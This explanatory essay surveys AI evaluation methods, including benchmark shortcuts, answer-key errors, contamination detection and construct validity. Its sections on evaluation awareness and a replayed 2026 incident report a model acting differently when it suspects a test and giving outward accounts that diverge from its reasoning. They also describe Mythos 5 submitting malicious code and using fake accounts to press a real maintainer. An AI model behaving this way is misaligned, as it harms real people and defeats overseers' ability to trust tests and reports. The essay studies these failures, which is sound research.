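All five features have to lie on one connected path, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. In Reynolds's example, a separate monitor correctly warns when a thermometer's readings drift, but the staff ignore every warning. The first four features are present, but nothing corrects the temperature record.

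Independence is the hardest feature to judge from the outside. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 two-option questions wrong, and two possible checkers would each get 20 wrong on their own. The first checker shares 16 of the model's 20 errors, and the second shares only 4.

| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that the checker disputes | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers that the checker disputes | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
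| Error rate among answers both agree on | 16 of 92 (17%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The second checker is far more useful if a person can review the 32 disputed answers. But if the system adopted a checker's answer in every dispute, neither checker would improve accuracy, because each would replace as many right answers as wrong ones. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to measure harmful interventions as well as successful corrections.

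A checker from another company may not be very independent. In Sánchez's audit, the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models. This fell to 0.21 under the provisional rescoring, so some of the apparent overlap came from the grader. Because some correlation remains, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

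### Retrieval that does no work

Many systems use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection and adds the results to the model's prompt. Reynolds calls retrieval decorative when it runs but supplies nothing that bears on the answer. The index may hold last year's guideline, the program may have split the document and returned the half without the dose, or it may find a passage that shares the question's wording but concerns a different drug. In each case, the system still appears to the user to have consulted a source.

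These faults affect how an evaluator should design a replacement test. If the evaluator changes the figure in the text the model receives, a system with an outdated index will pass, because the model follows the text it is given. To detect the outdated index, the evaluator has to change the hospital's official guideline and check whether the new figure appears in the answer.

A correction may also last only for one conversation. If a user points out a mistake and the model revises its answer, the next user may still get the original mistake unless the system stores the correction.

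### What would count against Reynolds

Reynolds predicts that a new source of information will help only with tasks that need it. His proposed test compares clinical questions that can be answered from guidelines or records with questions that depend on a current measurement of a particular patient. Document search should help mainly with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If document search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction.

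A second test would compare a checker related to the model with one developed independently, giving both the same information and matching their accuracy. If the checker that shares fewer of the model's errors were no better at correcting them, that would be evidence against his account of independence. The evaluator has to confirm that the new source was active and reached the system in time before counting any such failure against the theory.

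The strongest rival to Reynolds's account is the simpler theory that systems do better when they receive more of the relevant information. It also predicts the clinical result, because records and measurements are different pieces of information. Reynolds concedes this and proposes a harder test, in which researchers would describe each system in advance and then predict its performance on new combinations of tools and tasks. If a simple measure of the information supplied predicted the results equally well, Reynolds could no longer claim that his more complicated account predicts anything new.

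Nobody has yet run these tests on real systems, and the paper's simulations only check whether the proposed analysis could detect a difference. The theory could make no predictions beyond those of the simpler one. Even then, its list of five features would help an evaluator locate a fault, because each feature suggests an edit to try.

### Telling a model that the task is real

An evaluator can also keep the question and the evidence the same and change only how the prompt describes the situation. One version might present the task as a test and another as real work. This matters because a good test result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

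The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises that it is being evaluated, which may lead it to behave differently. It might behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because it takes the people in the scenario to be fictional.

Counting how often a model mentions that it may be being tested gives at best a lower limit on how often it suspects this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility, in the reasoning it writes before responding, in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. Someone who read only the responses could have missed these cases.

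Reading the private reasoning helps, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it, so the true share of transcripts in which the model detected signs of a test could be well above 29%. Even when the model mentions suspecting a test, the suspicion may not have changed what it did.

A model's account to users can also differ from its private reasoning. AISI had models continue transcripts in which a model had already begun to reason about sabotaging its task. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with its outward account of the work in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models, and AISI does not know why.

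Changing the description of the task partly removes the need for the model to mention its suspicions. If behaviour changes more than it does after an ordinary rewording, the description affects it. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the description, or it may disbelieve the claim that the task is real and behave the same way in both versions because it suspects both are tests.

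### Replaying an incident

An incident in July 2026 gave AISI a serious reason to run such an experiment. AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

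In the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI found that no harm resulted. In its first report on the incident, in August, AISI described the evidence as mixed on whether the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would be the obvious defence of its actions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test as a simulation. They examined the model's actions and reasoning, and asked it directly what was within the task's scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models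 from other companies, though the problems were particularly marked in Mythos 5.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises this work and includes the most direct test of the defence. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If the model had been attacking because it believed the target was fictional, a convincing statement that the target was real should have reduced the attacks.

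The model may not have believed the statement, and it would have been right to doubt it, because the replays were simulations. Its answers to the direct questions count against this explanation, since it often said that real people would be harmed. But a model's answer to a separate question about a situation may not match how it treats that situation during a long task. The replay therefore weakens the defence but does not rule it out.

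Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that uses a bad argument to conclude that nobody in a test is real could conclude the same about real people outside it.

The newer Claude models that AISI tested attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not would not settle the question, because the model may have been aware of the test without mentioning it. A stronger experiment would vary how realistic the simulation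 is and measure whether the attack rate changed.

An evaluator can vary the stated purpose of a task in the same way. For example, they could give a model the same coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as research on making models more capable, and compare how many it completes under each description.

### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

Asking a model why it gave an answer is easier than trying dozens of edits, but the explanation is hard to verify because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare it with. Researchers have instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. If the explanation is that a patient's age determined the diagnosis, a reader should be able to predict that the model would give a much younger patient a different diagnosis.

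Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two features. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model under study answers a yes-or-no question about the first case and explains its answer.
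2. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the second case, and predicts how the first model will answer the second case.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation added.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. With A₀ for the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ for their accuracy with it,

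normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, it has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictors. Averaged over five predictors, the gains for all 18 models were positive, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the largest possible gain given its inconsistency was 77.8%, and the actual gain was 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

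About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor was wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least informative on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, and most informative on diabetes, at 42.8%.

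A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it doesn't reflect the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. A model's own explanations had an advantage in all five model families, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 points, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

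### When looking inside the model added nothing

Another way to explain behaviour is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help with prediction. They began with odd responses to real users' prompts. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and gave the range of a function as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11.

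An AI agent looked for the cause of each behaviour by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original code, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The misleading names had apparently caused the error.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, since each came from an idea the agent had chosen to test.

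A predictor then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also consult one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

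| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. The tools still affected the predictions. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

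A likely reason is that the tools reported topics instead of causes. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only three of 479 claims in which the edit did matter. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a channel on the video site Twitch with "xqc", copied from an unrelated part of the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that editing the prompt would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had identified where the name came from.

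### Why the two results are compatible

Mayne and colleagues gave predictors a model's own account of its reasons, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave them readings of the model's internal activity. A statement such as "I chose this because of the patient's age" names a cause, even if it is sometimes the wrong one, but the output of the activation tools almost never named a cause at all.

The two studies also measured the gain from different starting points. Without an explanation, Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only a yes-or-no answer, so almost any account of the reasoning could add useful information. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors already had the model's full response, which often contained clues to the cause. The natural-language autoencoder picked up some relevant clues, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

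How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor. In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often false. Mayne and colleagues used mostly small or mid-sized predictors, so the gains they found might shrink with stronger ones. Neither study's main results show how well human readers would predict a model's behaviour from its explanations.

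Two studies conflict more directly over whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on identical data about one of them and found that the model predicting itself did no better than the other. Both findings may hold, because the first study compared explanations from models with no special training and the second compared yes-or-no predictions from trained models. A small advantage could also disappear once another model has seen thousands of examples of the original model's behaviour.

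Neither kind of explanation is a substitute for editing the prompt and running the model again when an evaluator can do so. An explanation still helps the evaluator choose which edit to try. If a triage model's stated reason for its advice is that a headache was sudden, the evaluator can make the headache gradual and see whether the advice changes.

Explanations would be most valuable when no such edit is available. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic has used such tools to look for a model's unstated suspicions that it is being tested. Researchers cannot check those readings by removing the suspicion from the prompt, because it was never written there. The tools have done well at finding unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but that behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. A suspicion triggered by small details of a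 scenario may be closer to the everyday behaviour on which the tools added nothing.

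## Diagnostic checks on the benchmark

A benchmark score can mislead if the answer options give away the correct answer, the answer key is wrong, or the model's training data includes the questions. Each problem needs its own diagnostic check.

| Rival explanation of a high score | Check |
|---|---|
| The options or the wording reveal the answer | Hide the question, passage or image |
| The answer key contains errors that favour the model | Solve a sample of the items again |
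| The model saw the items in training | Test for contamination, or write new items |
| These particular items happened to suit the model | Estimate how much the score would vary with other items |
| The test measures something other than its target | Compare the scores with other tests and with real outcomes |

### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input test removes part of the input that a model should need and measures how far its score stays above chance. The method became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A program that sees only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time. In 2018, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained programs on the second sentences alone. The program from Gururangan's team was right on about 67% of a widely used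 set, partly because people who wrote contradictions had often used negative words such as "nobody". *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes that researchers now use this approach to measure how much of an image benchmark a model can solve without the images.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried it on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", which is the wording of the civil code, and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions", which is not legal language. A model that knows the code might pick the right option without seeing the question.

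Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders. It was right 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and it got 1,419 questions right all eight times, when guessing would produce fewer than one. He then removed the questions it had answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% with the question text hidden.

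Some models beat 25% without reading the options at all. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items, and A was right on 29% of them. To allow for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's habits alone would earn:

score from habit = q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

Here q is the share of the model's answers in each position and g is the share of right answers there.

| | Score with options only | Score from habit |
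|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |

A cleaner method is to move the correct option into each of the four positions in turn and measure accuracy each time. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy for each position is the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%, an average of about 50%.

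The exam had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to reproduce it, since nobody could derive the examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. But with the question hidden, it scored no higher on those items than on the rest, so memorization does not seem to explain its score.

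Rewriting the wrong options did not solve the problem either. Accuracy fell to 16.8%, well below chance, which means the options still carry information, because a model could beat chance by avoiding the one that looks best. The format of the options mattered more. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options are combinations such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, and models that saw only the options did no better than chance.

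These results don't show that GPT-5.6 answered without using the questions when they were included. It scored about 96% with them, so it must have used them at least some of the time. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option image benchmark, with both the image and the question hidden, and likewise notes that a model able to use a shortcut does not necessarily use it. To find out whether it does, an evaluator would need a target edit that keeps the options but changes the question so that a different option becomes correct. The exam's purpose also matters, because recognising genuine law is a fair part of testing legal knowledge but not of testing the ability to apply the law to a case.

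### Image questions without the images

Partial-input scores on image benchmarks can be high. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, and they did worse when told in the prompt that there was no image and asked to guess. An evaluator who uses only this kind of prompt may therefore underestimate how well models can score without the images.

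The ratio of the two accuracies exaggerates it, however, because a model that gains nothing from the text still gets some answers right by luck. A better measure subtracts chance from both:

share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

*OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of six-option questions about cells, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 34.7% without images. The model kept 61% of its accuracy, but only 44% (18.0/40.6) of its margin above the 16.7% expected by chance. Two small models scored 13.7% without images, so a benchmark can pass this check with a weak model and fail it with a strong one. Images can still be useful even when a model scores well without them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) found shortcuts in every medical dataset it audited, yet models usually did best with the full input.

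Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A developer who trained an image model on the same questions could report a better-than-human score even if the model made little use of the X-rays.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on a benchmark's own questions as a routine check, because this distinguishes success based on patterns in the questions from success based on general knowledge. A small text-only model gained 17.9 points from training on the questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, so their wording follows patterns a model can learn. The model gained little on MMMU, a test of college subjects, but GPT-4o still answered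 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from general knowledge.

Removing every question that some model answers correctly without the image can discard good questions, because models sometimes guess correctly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 medical questions. For 86.2% of the yes-or-no questions, at least one model was right without the image, but five random guessers would have reached 96.9% (1 − 0.5⁵). This rule would therefore remove most of the yes-or-no questions, however good they were. Repeating each question with the options in different orders, as Ovcharov did, gives a better idea of which answers come from luck.

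### Errors in the answer key

An error in the answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake or has memorised the key. These errors matter most when the leading models have nearly equal scores, which is now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had largely lost the ability to separate the best models.

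Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the key is wrong for 50 of them. Two models, P and Q, take it.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 items with a correct key | 940 | 930 |
| Right answers on the 50 items with a wrong key | 48 | 30 |
| Answers that match the wrong key | 2 | 20 |
| Reported score | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| True accuracy | 98.8% | 96.0% |

P is better on both kinds of item but has the lower score. In general,

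reported gap = 0.95 × (gap on items with a correct key) + 0.05 × (gap on items with a wrong key)

where each gap is the difference in the share of answers that match the key. The last gap could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the 50 items with a wrong key could add up to 5 points to either model's reported lead. If P were right on all 50 and Q matched all 50 wrong keys, those items would add 5 points to Q's lead when they should have added 5 to P's, so the errors would shift the comparison by 10 points. The actual shift will usually be smaller, but adding more items with the same error rate does not reduce it, because it is not random noise.

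If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a model that always gave the right answer would score 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least 20 of the wrong keys, so the evaluator should suspect memorisation or a misconception that the model shares with whoever wrote the keys.

An easy way to find errors in a benchmark is to look for items on which every model gives the same answer and the key gives a different one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) does this with results that evaluators already have. The paper reports a bug in its own program, which had filled in some of the models' answers from the key. Fixing the bug multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven. A person still has to solve the flagged items, because the models may share a mistake.

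The search also misses any item where the models give the same wrong answer as the key. For an unbiased estimate of the error rate, experts need to solve a random sample of items without seeing the key. If they find 10 errors in 200 items, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%.

### Looking for leaked items

Altered problems give only indirect evidence of memorisation, so researchers have also tried to detect contamination directly. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that each of the usual methods needs something an auditor may not have:

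- Searching the training data for matching text requires the training data, which most developers do not publish. It also misses paraphrases.
- A canary is a unique string that a benchmark's creators put in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the files, but the creators must add it before they release the benchmark.
- Statistical tests look for unusually high token probabilities, since training on a text tends to make it more probable. They require access to those probabilities.

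A single item usually gives too weak a statistical signal to be useful, so auditors combine many items and compare them with a reference set that the model has not seen. The two sets must be alike in every other way. If the suspect items are old news articles and the reference items are recent ones, a program can tell them apart by topic without using the model. The best reference set comes from splitting the items at random before training and withholding half, but only the developer can do that. The next best is a newly written set such as GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8K in how often people solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

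In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (June 2026) tested three leading methods on models whose training data they knew.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect items with real items that the model has not seen | Can mistake other differences between the two sets for a sign of training |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Trains a small language model to write the reference items | Most benchmarks are too small to train a convincing writer |
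| CoDeC | Shows the model other items from the benchmark first, which should help less if it already knows the benchmark | Cannot reliably tell the part used in training from the rest of the benchmark |

The methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%. The failures included false alarms, missed contamination and inconclusive results. False alarms occurred with OLMo 2, an open model trained on the practice questions of the GSM8K benchmark but not on those of two others, MMLU and DROP. For all three sizes of the model, LLM Dataset Inference correctly detected training on GSM8K but also falsely reported training on MMLU and DROP.

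A high success rate can also be misleading. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave 15 verdicts on whether OLMo 2 models had been trained on a given dataset. It got 13 right, but answering "not trained" every time would have got 12 right. It failed to detect training on GSM8K in two of the three model sizes.

More data helps with some of these problems. In another experiment, the method's success rate rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32 when the researchers used reference items from a writer trained on nearly a full dataset, but few benchmarks contain that much text. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openly documented training data is a better basis for claims about contamination than any of these tests, which can only supplement it.

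Braun's method examines a model's activations and corrects for differences in wording between the two sets. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but accounting for uncertainty in the correction raised the p-value to 0.0745. He reported no contamination in any model but left open whether the method can detect it.

### The smallest leak a test could find

A test that finds no contamination may have had little chance of finding any. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, August 2026) shows how to tell when this is the case. Suppose a detector scores each of a benchmark's m items. Its efficacy, e, is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation for clean items. If a fraction α of the items has leaked, the average score shifts by αe standard deviations. The random error in that average is 1/√m standard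 deviations, so detection depends on the ratio of the two, αe√m.

For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a leak, this ratio must be about 2.49 (1.645 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.842 for the chance of detection). The smallest detectable fraction is therefore

α_min ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

| Efficacy | 200 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 31% | 14% |
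| 0.5 | 35% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 4% |

With 1,000 items and an efficacy of 0.5, an auditor would miss a leak of 100 items about half the time. If the model would otherwise have got 70% of those items right, memorising them all would add 3 points to its score, which is often enough to change a ranking. A report of "no contamination found" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the smallest leak that the test could have found, as in "no contamination found, with an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 16% or more".

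Even these figures are optimistic. The efficacy the researchers measured on one set of items predicted fairly well how the chance of detection would vary on another. But when they used the formula to calculate how many items were needed, the number was too low in all nine valid experiments, and the chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. This may be because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution of averages, which may not hold for small samples, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. Simulating the actual test worked better, giving enough items in six of the nine experiments, a number that was just short or unclear in two, and no number in the last.

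How well the detector works also depends on how the items leaked. The researchers added questions from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, to the data used to further train a small model, four times each, and compared the detector's scores with those after training without them. The scores shifted by 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. When they added only the answers, the shift was −0.01, indistinguishable from no leak. A report of no contamination should therefore state the kind of leak it rules out, as well as the size.

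An outside auditor of a closed model usually has no items known to be in the training data, and so cannot measure efficacy. The auditor can only show how the smallest detectable leak changes with the assumed efficacy, as in the table.

### Private and newly written tests

Contamination is hard to detect, so it is better to prevent it. One way is to keep the items private, as ConfidenceBench did. Another is to keep writing new ones. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent sources and scores responses against objective answers.

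Keeping questions private and replacing them with new ones both have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a private answer key or look for shortcuts in private questions, so they have to trust the organisation that holds them. Testing a commercial model through the company's servers also reveals the questions to the company, which can keep them unless a contract forbids it. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in scores between editions may not reflect a change in the models.

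Keeping a benchmark private would not by itself remove textual clues, although Asadi and colleagues propose it for that purpose as well as to deal with leaks. Their text-only model had never seen the held-out X-ray questions, but the people or programs that wrote those questions had left the same patterns in them as in the public ones. Private benchmarks therefore need partial-input checks as much as public ones do.

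### These items or items like them?

An accuracy score can describe a model's performance on the items in a test or on the wider set of items those items represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

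Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error. Suppose a model takes a 100-item test ten times and gets the same 80 items right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 80%, but with a margin of about 8 points, because the model might have scored higher or lower on another 100 items. Repeating the same test does not reduce this margin.

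Now suppose a different model has an 80% chance of getting each item right on each attempt. One run leaves a margin of about 8 points for both kinds of accuracy, and ten runs reduce it to about 2.5. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting item i right, with N items and K runs of each, the variances are

benchmark accuracy: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (N²K)

generalized accuracy: S² / N

where S² is the variance of the items' average scores. An evaluator who uses the second formula to compare two models on a fixed test will overstate the uncertainty, and one who uses the first to predict performance on new questions will understate it.

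Item-level models go further by estimating how hard each item is. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that model j gets item i right depends on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ_j − b_i

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 3. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, often a bell curve, so results from many models help to estimate each difficulty. In tests with 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The gain depends on the assumptions being roughly right.

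Difficulty estimates can also help find problems in a benchmark. NIST's *New Report* gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the models' results. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty. An item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong is worth checking, because its answer key may be wrong.

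In the same analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Some table questions were much harder than others, but the models tended to get the same ones right each time. The argument questions varied less in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. An evaluator would therefore learn more by adding new table questions and rerunning the argument questions.

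Generalized accuracy still depends on what the items represent. If a medical benchmark takes all its cases from one textbook, the interval describes performance on similar textbook cases, not on patients. A statistical model cannot correct for kinds of cases that are missing from the benchmark.

### Comparing one test with others

Even a clean test with a correct answer key may measure the wrong ability. Researchers can check for this by correlating test scores with other measures, as Cronbach and Meehl showed with their example of the sweating students. The evidence is usually called convergent, discriminant and criterion validity.

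A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same or related abilities. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with those of tests of unrelated abilities. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 across many models, but each also correlates at 0.9 with a history quiz. The mathematics tests converge, but these correlations are no evidence that they measure mathematics specifically, because a general tendency to do well on benchmarks would produce the same result.

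A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome that people care about. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms based on its reasoning scores, which makes sense only if models with higher scores fill in the forms better.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis released more widely in February 2026, examined results from 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so Kearns wanted to separate the effect of size from more specific abilities. His "structured capabilities model" does this in two steps. For language model j with n_j parameters (the numbers it learns in training), ability k is

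ability_jk = w_k log(n_j) + r_jk

and its adjusted score on puzzle set i is

score_ij = L_i1 ability_j1 + … + L_i5 ability_j5 + e_ij

The weight w_k measures how strongly ability k rises with size, and r_jk is the part that size does not explain. L_ik measures how much puzzle set i depends on ability k, and e_ij is error specific to that set. The adjustment accounts for guessing and for scores flattening near 0% and 100%. If two sets measure the same ability, both should have large values of L for it (convergent validity), and an unrelated set should have a smaller one (discriminant validity).

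A standard analysis without size or the adjustment found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He counts this more even split as an advantage of his approach. But the adjustment alone gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so adding size does not seem to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, while the other measures of fit got slightly worse.

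Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one puzzle set at a time, fitting each method to the lower-scoring 80% of models and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. But his model beat the existing method on only 12 of the 19 sets, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

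The method is promising, but the agreement is weak evidence that the factors are real abilities. All 19 sets come from one benchmark and use multiple choice, so skill with that format could produce some of the agreement. A stronger test of a "reasoning" factor would include tasks with written answers and an outcome outside the benchmark.

### Does a benchmark need a theory?

Evaluators need to know which correlations to expect before they can interpret the ones they find. Freiesleben argues that researchers should set out those expectations before they write a benchmark. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning scores should then rise with working memory scores but be largely independent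 of emotional intelligence. If they don't follow this pattern, researchers must revise either the tests or the theory.

Messick and the psychologist Michael Kane instead start from how people want to use a score. They hold that the evaluator should set out the argument from the score to a particular conclusion or decision, and defend each step. A tax office might argue that its test forms resemble the ones it receives, that the marking is accurate, and that next year's forms will not be very different. It could support all three claims without a theory of reasoning.

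Freiesleben objects that this approach gives little guidance on what an abstract word like "reasoning" means. When people hear that a model reasons well, they expect it to have the abilities that usually accompany reasoning in humans, and a benchmark for reasoning should test that expectation. Kane himself accepts that conclusions about abstract abilities usually need a theory of how those abilities are related. Freiesleben accepts that arguments about use will matter more once researchers understand the abilities better and turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

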